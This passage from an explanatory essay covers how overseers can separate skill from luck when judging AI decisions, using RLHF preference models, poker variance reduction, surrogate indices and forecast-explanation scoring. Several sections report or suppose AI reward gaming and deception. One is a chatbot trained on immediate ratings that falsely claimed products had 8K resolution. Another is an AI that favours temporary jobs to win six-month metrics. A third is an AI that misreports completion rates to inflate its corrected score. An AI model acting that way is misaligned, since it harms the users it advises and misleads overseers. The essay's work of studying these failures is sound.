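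An AI judge's training data is unlikely to mention Dana, but it may include the news that the car factory in her town closed that spring. The agency could use a judge whose training data ended before the decision, or remove dates and place names from the files.

### Scoring regret instead of reward

Even with careful raters, the training method may interpret their choices as judgments about results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, criticise the usual method for this reason. They study tasks with several steps, in which raters compare short clips of an AI's behaviour. The usual method assumes that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called its partial return:

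**P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)**

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under this formula, buying a lottery ticket looks like a good decision whenever the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues propose using regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Let V*(s) be the expected future reward in situation s if the AI makes the best decisions from then on. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected future reward if it takes action a first and makes the best decisions afterwards. Then

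**regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]**

**P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)**

Both V* and Q* are averages over everything that could happen, so regret doesn't depend on how lucky the AI was. If the better course for an applicant offers a 62% chance of work and the other offers 60%, the scores are:

| Course and result | Reward | Regret |
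|---|---|---|
| Better course, finds work | 1 | 0 |
| Better course, does not | 0 | 0 |
| Worse course, finds work | 1 | 0.02 |
| Worse course, does not | 0 | 0.02 |

Knox and colleagues prove that the choice of formula can matter even with unlimited data. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns a prize or −10 with equal probability. On average, the risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. A rater who always prefers the higher reward ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so the labels don't show which action is better. A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, whether it wins or loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

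This proof assumes that raters always choose consistently. If they sometimes pick the smaller reward, and do so more often when the two rewards are close, the pattern of their choices contains information about the size of the prize.

A win-or-lose label omits the size of the difference between two outcomes, so it can hide rare disasters. A provider that earns +1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise beats a safe option worth 0 in 90% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels would score the provider ln 9, or about 2.2, above the safe option, although the safe option is better on average. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

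Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by collecting 1,812 choices from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The regret formula predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Training with either formula produced near-optimal driving when the set of choices was large, but the regret formula did so more often when the set was small.

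However, the van's movements involved no chance, so a clip's regret depended only on the van's starting position, the reward it collected and the position it ended up in. Raters who cared only about how well things turned out could therefore have given the same labels as raters who judged the decisions. The result shows that people consider the van's future prospects as well as the reward it collected, but it doesn't show that they disregard luck.

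Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added chance by building tunnels that send the van to a random exit. They asked ten people "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and another ten "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording didn't bring choices significantly closer to the regret formula. They also asked another ten people which path they would prefer to start with. That wording did bring choices significantly closer to the formula, although the researchers had meant it to draw attention to where the van ended up. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the first wording.

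Training raters is another option. In the game without chance, teaching people to calculate regret brought their choices closer to the formula, but the effect disappeared when they moved to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation was too tiring. Showing raters each clip's regret also worked, but a developer who could already calculate regret would have little need for raters.

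The regret formula also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. In job training, they would have to know that welding gives Dana a slightly better chance than nursing, which is what the agency is trying to find out.

For chatbots, changing what raters judge may matter more than changing the formula. When each clip is a single answer, both formulas compare one number per answer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret, the standard method learns roughly how far each answer falls short of the best one, though developers call the result a reward. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn to score decisions if its raters judge decisions.

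### The case for showing results

Raters who don't see the results have to predict them, and the AI can influence their predictions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. When the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

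Their solution, hindsight simulation, simulates what happens after the conversation before asking for a rating. The customer chooses a product, learns whether it meets their needs, and then rates the chatbot. The simulated result doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false promise leads to a disappointing purchase and a low rating.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Actual benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The return rate is the share of buyers who chose to send the product back:

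| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown that one gave much worse advice.

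This is strong evidence against relying on first impressions, but the shopping task involved very little luck. Whether the television had 8K resolution was already settled when the chatbot recommended it, so learning the result corrected the customer's ignorance about the product. The equivalent in job training would be telling raters that a course had lost its accreditation before the AI chose it, which is very different from telling them that Dana is unemployed.

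Showing raters noisy results offers some protection against false promises, and more when the harm is larger. Suppose one policy gets 60% of people into work and another gets 62%, but an AI's flattering descriptions lead raters to prefer the worse policy's assignments in 70% of pairs. If the raters then see the results, favour whoever found work, and keep their first impression when both or neither did, they will still prefer the worse policy's assignments in 59% of pairs. But if the AI instead flatters a fraudulent provider that gets only 20% of people into work, seeing the results would lead the same raters to prefer the better policy's assignments in 62% of pairs.

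### Hiding one result or simulating many

Showing raters many results for the same decision would reveal the consequences without giving one lucky result so much weight. Dana can take only one course, and only once, so the other results would have to come from a simulator. A single simulated result would not help, because simulated luck could sway raters as easily as real luck. A hundred results per course would still often favour the wrong course, but simulated results are easy to produce, so the agency could run 10,000 for each course and show raters the two success rates.

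The rater's judgment would then depend on the simulator. If the simulator wrongly gives nursing a 63% chance and welding 62%, more simulations will make the wrong choice look more certain. Liang and colleagues point out that an AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user. That prevents one kind of manipulation, but training would still steer the AI toward courses that the simulator overrates.

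*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang et al., 2026) applies a similar approach to social dialogue. An earlier method, Sotopia-RL, uses a language model to judge how much each remark in a finished conversation contributed to the outcome, so a remark can get credit because the other person happened to respond well. *SAVOIR* instead estimates how each remark changes the outcomes the conversation could have. It takes up to 200 different subsets of the agent's remarks, simulates two continuations from each, and scores the results. Each remark's reward is its estimated average contribution to those scores, and a reward model learns to predict it.

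On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, the agent trained this way scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 6.68 for the Sotopia-RL agent and 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. With so few scenarios, some of the difference could be luck. GPT-4o was also the judge, so the scores don't measure how well the agent would negotiate with real people.

Showing raters a range of results also brings in their attitudes to risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated 50 results for each action of a robot moving among pedestrians. They used artificial raters who gave rare events extra weight, replacing a probability p with

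**w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)**

With γ = 0.61, one of the settings tested, raters treat a 1% chance of a collision as about 8%. A reward model that assumed raters weigh probabilities accurately learned worse values from these choices than one that allowed for the distortion. This work is preliminary and used no human raters. It also leaves open whether the agency should correct for such caution, since a rater may overestimate a small risk or may care a great deal about avoiding it.

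For the job-training AI, raters should probably see the verified facts available when it made the decision, but not what happened to Dana. They could also see how often earlier applicants like her found work after each course. These success rates would help protect raters against pleasant promises, and because they come from real people, they don't require a simulator. The rates would still be misleading if the people who took each course differed in ways the files don't record.

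## Can luck be subtracted from an outcome score?

An overseer can remove some luck from a score by measuring something that reflects luck and has a known average. In poker, where the odds of the cards are known, this can cut the number of hands needed to judge a player by 90%. The reduction is usually much smaller in job training, because many of the events that decide whether someone finds work are hard to measure and have unknown odds.

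Statisticians call the method a control variate. Suppose Y is a score and L is a measure of luck that averages zero. The overseer replaces Y with Y − cL, where c is a fixed number. This leaves the long-run average unchanged, but if good luck tends to raise both L and Y, the corrected score varies less. With the best choice of c,

**variance of the corrected score = (1 − r²) × variance of Y**

where r is the correlation between L and Y. The number of results the overseer needs falls in the same proportion. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of them, and saving nine-tenths takes a correlation of about 0.95.

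### Poker, where the odds are known

In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, note that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Their method corrects a player's winnings for each random event in a hand:

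**correction = average value of everything that could have happened − value of what did happen**

The value here is an estimate of how many chips the player will win or lose on the hand. A lucky card therefore lowers the corrected score and an unlucky one raises it. Good poker players also choose some of their actions at random to stay unpredictable. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, the method corrects for the luck in those choices too.

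Burch and colleagues illustrate this with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Player 1 has a queen and player 2 has a king. Neither bets at first. The shared card is a jack, player 2 raises, and player 1 calls and loses 5 chips. To see the corrections at work, suppose that player 1's strategy is to call half the time here and otherwise fold, which would lose only 1 chip. With invented values for the earlier stages, the corrections are:

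| Event | Average value beforehand | Value afterwards | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets a queen and player 2 a king | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| The shared card is a jack | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Player 2 raises | −2 | −3 | none |
| Player 1 calls | −3 | −5 | +2 |

The corrected result is −5 + 4 = −1. The remaining −1 is the effect of player 2's raise, which the evaluator can't correct for without knowing player 2's strategy. The full method also averages over the other cards player 1 could have held, since player 2 couldn't see player 1's hand.

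The corrections average zero even if the values are wrong. Just before the shared card is dealt, the deck holds two jacks, a queen and a king. Suppose the evaluator gives these cards values of −2, +11 and −3, which is far too optimistic about the queen. A jack is twice as likely as either of the others, so the average value is 1, and the corrections are +3 for a jack, −10 for the queen and +4 for the king. Weighted by the same probabilities, the corrections average zero. Bad values can make the score noisier, but they don't favour either player in the long run. The method does need the right probabilities, which in poker come from the deck.

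Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, in which a program played against itself:

| Score | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25.96 | 100% |
| Corrected for the cards | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also averaged over other hands the player could have held | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

How much of the standard deviation AIVAT removes depends on how well its value estimates fit the players. In Leduc hold'em, it removed 99.8% with almost perfect estimates, but between 48% and 75% when the opponent called or raised at random, which the estimates didn't account for.

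Correcting for luck can reverse the apparent result. Pluribus, an AI for six-player poker, lost an average of 0.07 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 0.088. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that correcting for luck with AIVAT changed this loss to a win of 0.048, with a standard error of 0.025. An earlier method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard error only to 0.085. Much of AIVAT's advantage probably came from using the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. An overseer could ask an AI's developer to record its action probabilities.

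How much luck there is to subtract depends on how luck is defined. In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) analysed 150,000 hands against the poker AI DeepStack and found that the cards typically explained only 0% to 2% of the variance in a player's profit per hand. They measured how much a given order of the deck helps a player on average, over all the ways that player and DeepStack might play it. This measure excludes luck that depends on what the players do, such as getting a good card just after making a large bet.

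The same kind of luck affects job training. Suppose each town gets either a new hospital or a new factory, with equal probability, and the AI sends half its applicants to nursing and half to welding. The hospital helps the nurses and the factory helps the welders, so the town's overall placement rate may be the same either way. In that case, the new employer would explain none of the variance by Cloud and Laber's measure, even though it largely determined who found work.

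### Splitting a result into skill and luck

Few tasks outside games come with known odds. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, developed a way for an AI to learn the corrections from experience. They treat chance as a second player, called nature, which decides what happens after each of the AI's actions. Leaving aside the usual discounting of later rewards, they split each result into three parts:

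**result = V(start) + sum of A (skill) + sum of B (luck)**

Here V is the average result the AI gets from a given situation. A is the difference an action makes to the expected result, compared with the AI's average action in that situation. B is the difference made by what happens next:

**B = V(new situation) − average V of the situations that could have followed**

Suppose the AI sends half of all applicants like Dana to welding, where 62% find work, and half to nursing, where 60% do. Of those who take welding, 80% complete the course and then have a 70% chance of work, while the other 20% drop out and have a 30% chance. If the AI sends Dana to welding, and she drops out but finds work anyway, her result splits as follows:

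| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average result for applicants like Dana | 0.61 |
| Skill: the AI chooses welding | +0.01 |
| Luck: Dana drops out | −0.32 |
| Luck: Dana finds work anyway | +0.70 |
| Result | 1.00 |

If an overseer subtracts all the luck, the score is 0.62 whether or not Dana finds work. That is the model's forecast for welding, so the overseer is judging the AI by the forecast instead of the result.

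Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on five simple video games, with the AI learning partly from records of its own earlier play. Three of the games contained random events. The table gives the average scores in those games for the longest sequences of actions they tried:

| Game | No correction | Skill term only | Skill and luck terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2.0 | 215.4 | 268.9 |
| Freeway | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
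| Seaquest | 4.0 | 821.6 | 1,225.3 |

The luck term helped in all three games with random events, though the skill term made a much bigger difference. In the two games without random events, adding the luck term slightly lowered the score in one and raised it in the other. Pan and Schölkopf suspect it helped there because the AI couldn't see everything that affected the game.

Leaving out the luck term can also bias what the AI learns from old records. In one of their examples, half the time the game ends immediately with a reward of 0. Otherwise, the AI chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Suppose the records come from a policy that chose the higher reward half the time, and the AI uses them to evaluate a new policy that would choose it 90% of the time. The new policy would earn 0.45 on average, but without the luck term the method estimates 0.34, no matter how many records there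 are.

The method has to learn the odds of nature's moves as well as the values. Doing this with a separate neural network raised the training time from about 2 hours to about 15. In a job market the odds would be much harder to learn, and mistakes about them are more serious than mistakes about values. Suppose an overseer corrects welding's results for the luck of who completes the course:

| The overseer's beliefs | Corrected success rate |
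|---|---|
| All correct | 62% |
| 80% complete (correct), but completers have a 90% chance of work and dropouts 10% | 62% |
| 90% complete (wrong), with the correct chances of work | 66% |

In the last row, the overseer treats too many dropouts as bad luck. The resulting 4-point error is twice the gap between the two policies. Collecting more results would not reduce the error if the overseer kept the same belief about luck.

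*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a related method, deals with delay more than with luck. It spreads a late reward over the earlier steps that changed the predicted reward, without changing which policy is best. If an applicant got an early interview by chance, the AI would still receive part of the reward.

### Giving every attempt the same luck

Developers who control the random events can give every attempt the same ones, so they don't need to estimate the effect of those events. GRPO, the training method that scores each of a model's responses against the others in its group, normally compares attempts with different luck. In *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), all eight attempts at a task share the same random events. If a search for a customer's order fails the first time in one attempt, it also fails the first time in any other attempt that makes the same search.

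Sakib defines the luck share as the fraction of reward variance that comes from these events. When two attempts share the same events, the variance of the difference between their rewards falls by exactly that fraction. With a luck share of 0.35, it takes about 1.5 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision when the attempts have separate luck as when they share it.

In the experiment, Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated office. In one version, each use of a tool had a 25% chance of a fault. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. Sakib ran each version three times with shared events and three times with separate ones. Only one run had started when Sakib set the criteria for success.

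With tool faults, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training. The models trained on shared events succeeded in 66.8% of final test attempts, compared with 61.8% for the others, and the gains in the three pairs of runs were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. However, the experiment missed its main criterion, which required performance throughout training to improve by an average of at least 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and to improve in every pair. The average gain was 0.037, but one pair showed a loss of 0.002. With grading errors, the average gain was only 0.003. Three pairs are too few to show whether sharing luck reliably helps a model learn.

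Sharing random events across a group's attempts can also give every attempt the same reward, and the model learns nothing from such a group. With tool faults, this happened in just over half of the groups of eight attempts with shared events, compared with about 13% of groups without shared events.

Sakib gives an example in which shared luck makes comparisons more precise but training noisier. A model makes eight attempts at a task with one right and one wrong action, and the grader marks 10% of successes as failures. Sharing the grading errors across attempts lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but makes the variance of the training update 2.2 times as large. A shared error turns every success in the group into a failure, so the model learns nothing from that group. Separate errors usually affect only one or two of the successes, and the rest still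 train the model toward the right action. The example shows only that sharing luck can make training noisier. In the office experiment, sharing events made updates less variable at all eight stages of training that Sakib checked, by 21% to 30% for grading errors and 40% to 63% for tool faults.

An agency can cancel the luck that applicants in a town share by running both job-training policies in every town, if that luck affects both policies equally. Suppose, as before, that each town has 100 applicants, whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.01. The agency needs about 18,600 applicants per policy if each town uses one policy, but about 9,200 if every town uses both. This method can't reduce the number much further, because almost all of the luck belongs to individual applicants, and the agency can't repeat a person's year.

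### Judging managers against their peers

Employers face the same problem when they judge managers by results. Under the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1979, a manager's pay should depend on any measure that adds information about what the manager did. The results of similar firms add such information when the same events affect all of them.

Suppose a recession or boom typically moves every employment office's placement rate by 5 points, and luck specific to each office typically moves its rate by another 2.5 points. One office's rate then varies by about 5.6 points for reasons its manager doesn't control. Subtracting the average rate of ten similar offices lowers this to about 2.6 points. If the offices shared no such events, the subtraction would make the score slightly noisier, because it adds the other offices' luck.

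Companies often fail to subtract luck when they set executive pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that the pay of American chief executives rose about as much for lucky gains, such as those from a higher oil price, as for gains in general. Companies with stronger oversight, for example from a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck. Oil prices are public, so these companies could have measured the luck. They had too little incentive to subtract it.

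Comparison with peers works only if the same events affect everyone to a similar degree and the peers don't all make the same mistakes. If every job-training AI sends too many people into a declining industry, all their placement rates fall together and each looks average. WOMAC, which scores forecasters against their most accurate peers, has a similar weakness. The overseer also has to decide whether the AI chose to be exposed to an event. For example, an AI that sent all of a town's applicants to a course for one car factory chose to depend on that factory, even though it didn't cause the factory to close.

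### Early results in place of late ones

Another way to reduce noise is to judge a policy by its early results, before later luck can affect people. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into a prediction of the late one. The prediction is based on records of one group of people that contain both early and late results. An experiment on a different group, with only early results, then shows how the policy changes the predicted late result.

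"The Surrogate Index" tests whether early results can stand in for long-term ones, using data from a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. The long-term results from one location, Riverside, were set aside, and data from three other locations were used to learn how early results predict later ones. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect there on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-term results, a gain in precision that would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many people.

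The method needs three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison:** Once the analyst adjusts for background, nothing else that affects the results differs between people in the programme and the rest. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** The programme affects the late result only through the early results.
- **Comparability:** Early results predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data.

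The second assumption can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose 60% of the better job-training policy's applicants are in work after six months. Of those, 80% are in work after a year, compared with 35% of the rest, which gives 62% overall. If the same rates apply to the worse policy and 60% of its applicants are in work after a year, about 55.6% must have been in work after six months. Detecting this 4.4-point gap takes about 1,900 applicants for each policy, compared with 9,300 for the 2-point gap after a year, and the results arrive six months sooner. But if the first policy's early lead came from temporary jobs that end within the year, the two policies might be equally good after a year, and the index would still put the first one 2 points ahead.

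Riverside encouraged people to take any job available, and its large early effects on employment and earnings shrank over nine years, according to *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024). *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reports that assuming the early effect would continue gives the wrong answer. The study's version of the index came closer to the true effect as the researchers added more quarters of data and included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

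Hidden traits such as ability or motivation can also bias the index, because they can affect both early and late results. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, adjust for these traits using stand-ins such as test scores from before the programme. They tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme for young people, and their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. They still have to assume that the programme affects late results only through the early ones.

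Technology companies often use a simpler version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes companies that use the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate its long-run effect. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of early measures that have matched long-term effects in several past studies, which would make the surrogacy assumption more believable for a new programme of the same kind.

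The assumption that early results predict late ones would be less believable for an AI trained on the index. An AI rewarded for employment after six months has an incentive to favor courses that lead to temporary jobs, whereas nobody chose the courses in the old records to raise six-month employment. The agency would need to keep checking some applicants' late results to see whether the early ones still predicted them.

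### What background data save in job training

The agency can also correct for differences between applicants. Half of them have an 82% chance of work and half have a 42% chance. In a trial with 400 applicants for each policy, the stronger half might, by luck, make up 55% of one policy's applicants and 50% of the other's. Two equally good policies would then look 2 percentage points apart. An imbalance at least that large occurs in about one in six such trials.

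To correct for it, the overseer subtracts each applicant's predicted chance of finding work from the result and adds back the average of 62%. Finding work then counts as 0.8 for a stronger applicant and 1.2 for a weaker one. Random assignment guarantees that the predictions average the same under both policies in the long run, so the correction averages zero even if no one knows the true odds.

The saving equals the share of the variance that the predictions explain. If background data explain 20%, the number of applicants falls from 9,300 to about 7,500 for each policy. The table applies the same formula to other levels of predictability:

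| Variance explained | Example | Applicants needed for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Typical outcome in the survey of American teenagers | 9,100 |
| 5% | Layoffs in the Fragile Families Challenge | 8,900 |
| 17% | Predictions based on interview transcripts | 7,700 |
| 20% | Good background data | 7,500 |
| 50% | Household income six years ahead | 4,700 |
| 90% | As large a reduction as AIVAT achieves in poker | 900 |

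Adjustment therefore helps least when outcomes are noisiest. If layoffs are almost impossible to predict, adjusting for background data removes almost none of the noise from a comparison of layoff rates.

Background data can correct for luck in which applicants each policy received, but not for outcome noise. Removing outcome noise requires information about later events, such as a factory closing. The overseer also needs to know how likely the event was and whether the AI's choices affected it.

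### Who supplies the model of luck?

Someone who adjusts a model of luck after seeing the results can use it to support almost any conclusion. Kim and Sandholm showed this with the 10,000 Pluribus hands. They chose the values of different situations so that the corrected scores for the hands already played would vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win by more than 2 big blinds per hand, when players regard even 0.1 as an immense win rate. They can't all have won, because one player's winnings in poker are another's losses. By choosing other values, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won, and also that the same player had lost.

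This doesn't contradict the proof that the corrections average zero over all the hands that could occur, because that proof assumes the evaluator chooses the values without looking at the results. In any particular set of hands, some cards come up more often than expected, and someone who knows which ones can choose values that exploit this. Kim and Sandholm therefore recommend fixing the values before the evaluation. They also say that the original analysis of Pluribus was sound.

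They also show that an unbiased but poor model can add noise. When they trained a model on a small sample of hands, correcting with it raised the standard error from 0.088 to 0.099 big blinds per hand. Giving less weight to hands where the model's predictions were less certain lowered it to 0.075. They report that this weighting reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with the unweighted correction, but the reduction is about 27% compared with no correction.

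In job training, the AI may be the best available predictor because it has read the transcripts. An overseer can use its predictions in a randomised trial without trusting it. If the AI records them before the random assignment and can't change them afterwards, even deliberately false predictions won't favour either policy on average. They could make the comparison noisier, but the overseer can limit this by estimating c from the data, since the estimate will be close to zero if the predictions are useless.

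Explanations of what happened after the decision need much more caution. An AI could claim that 90% of applicants normally complete a course when only 80% do, which would make its dropouts look unlucky and add 4 points to its corrected success rate. The overseer could show that the claim is false with the records of about 200 applicants. Claims about rarer events take more records to check. Finding out whether factory closures affect 1% or 2% of towns each year would take about 1,000 town-years of records (at 5% significance and 80% power).

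The overseer also has to decide in advance which events to correct for. Suppose factories close in 10% of towns, lowering the placement rate there by 20 points, and open in another 10%, raising it by 20 points. Correcting for both leaves the average unchanged. If the AI's developer reports only the closures and the overseer adds back the lost placements, the AI's average rises by 2 points, making the 60% policy look as good as the 62% one.

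## Can decisions be judged by their reasoning instead of their results?

Decisions can be judged by their reasoning to some extent. An overseer who reads the reasons for a decision can often tell that it is poor before any result arrives, but reasons are a weak guide to which of two sound decisions is better. The overseer also needs some results to learn which kinds of reasoning to trust.

### Explanation Quality Markers

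Forecasting tournaments are a good place to test whether reasons reveal good judgment, because contestants can explain their forecasts and researchers later learn what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast had a written explanation of at least ten words, and half of the explanations had 35 words or fewer.

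The researchers listed 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. The patterns include "Statistical Reasoning", such as looking up how often similar events have happened, and "Simplification Bias", which means oversimplifying a complex situation. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points on every pattern, depending on how clearly the pattern was present. Scoring the whole set cost about $400. The researchers then used a regression to combine the points into one score, and tested that score on explanations they had not used to fit the regression.

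They measured a forecast's accuracy by how far its Brier score beat that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it on the same question. For a forecaster, they averaged accuracy over a season. The table gives the correlations with accuracy:

| Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Quality Markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| The markers on a newer set of forecasts | 0.16 | 0.46 |

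Information in GPT-4o's training data about how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out may have influenced its scores. To test this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to 42,809 explanations from another study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations, shown in the last row, fell only slightly.

Over 90% of the reasoning patterns clearly linked to forecast accuracy were linked in the predicted direction. Accurate forecasters tended to give reasons that matched their stated probability and to consider how much time was left for the event to happen. Extreme confidence, reliance on gut feeling and looking only for confirming evidence were associated with worse forecasts.

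### Why a correlation of 0.19 can be respectable

A correlation of 0.19 means the markers account for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of individual forecasts. Outcome noise would keep this figure low even for a perfect judge of reasoning.

Suppose every event has a 62% chance and the crowd's forecast is exactly right. Half of the individual forecasts are good and miss by 5 points, and the other half are poor and miss by 20. A poor forecast of 82% still beats the crowd whenever the event happens. Let B be the variance in accuracy that comes from the difference between good and poor forecasters, and W the variance that luck adds on one question. If a reader could tell perfectly which forecasters were good, the correlation with their average accuracy over n questions would be

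**√[B / (B + W/n)]**

Here B is about 0.00035 and W about 0.020, so luck contributes more than 50 times as much variance as quality on a single question:

| Questions averaged | Correlation for a perfect reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.80 |

Real forecasts differ in more ways than these, so 0.13 is not the ceiling for the tournament. The rise from 0.19 to 0.51 also comes partly from averaging many explanations, which gives a better picture of how a person reasons than one short note does.

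Karvetski and colleagues compared the markers with other information an overseer might have, using each season's data to predict the next. The table gives average correlations for 990 forecasters, with forecaster accuracy adjusted for how many questions each person answered:

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Quality Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
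| Size of forecast revisions | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Length of explanation | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is the best way to judge a forecaster, but it takes months to build. The markers require only one explanation, so they are most useful for judging new forecasters.

The markers are also much better at identifying weak forecasts than at identifying the best ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts by marker score into nine equal groups. Average accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

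This is probably partly because Brier scores barely separate good forecasts from excellent ones. It is probably also because some faults are visible in the text, whereas a good forecast also depends on accurate facts. GPT-4o looked for patterns and was not told to check facts, so an explanation with a false base rate of 40% can score the same as one with the true rate of 60%.

The scores are weak at the top of their range, which limits how an overseer can use them. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged only the forecasts with the best-scoring explanations, the result was hardly better than averaging all of them. Choosing forecasters by their average marker score worked better.

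### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of each other's explanations on a five-point scale. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the markers on 5,190 explanations. For single forecasts, the correlation with accuracy was 0.07 for the human ratings and 0.23 for the markers. For forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

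The raters generally liked the right things, such as facts and concrete detail, but gave them the wrong weights. Length correlated with their ratings at 0.62 but almost not at all with accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, but it barely affected the ratings once the researchers controlled for the other patterns.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the raters because GPT-4o was given the forecaster's probability and they were not, so they could not check whether the reasons matched the forecast. In the newer study, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did (0.19 against 0.16), but they were worse at identifying good forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). Those raters also favoured longer explanations.

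The length of an explanation is some evidence of the writer's skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) reports that the 500 best forecasters on a public website wrote an average of 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation, while the 500 worst wrote 47. Good forecasters may put in more effort. But among explanations in the tournament, longer ones did not signal better forecasts, so an overseer who rewards length will mostly get longer explanations rather than better forecasts.

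### Rewarding people for process or for results

If reasoning predicts accuracy, it may make sense to reward people for reasoning well, regardless of their luck. The tournament's organisers tried this in its last season, in an experiment with 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions over ten months. They trained the participants in the same guidelines, such as looking for comparable past events, then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

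Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of the explanations. The organisers assured the process group that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores.

The group judged on accuracy nevertheless forecast best. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, its average forecasts scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. Its lead over the process group grew during the season. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, but rewarding people for using them did not produce the most accurate group.

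Process rewards did change the explanations. Readers revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. The revisions improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, so the process group's explanations were more persuasive but no more reliable.

Rewarding results worked well in the experiment even though results are noisy. Participants could answer over a hundred questions, and those judged on accuracy got their scores as the questions resolved, which gave luck a chance to average out. A caseworker who waits a year for each result would learn much less. The experiment also tried only one process score, and a different one might have worked better.

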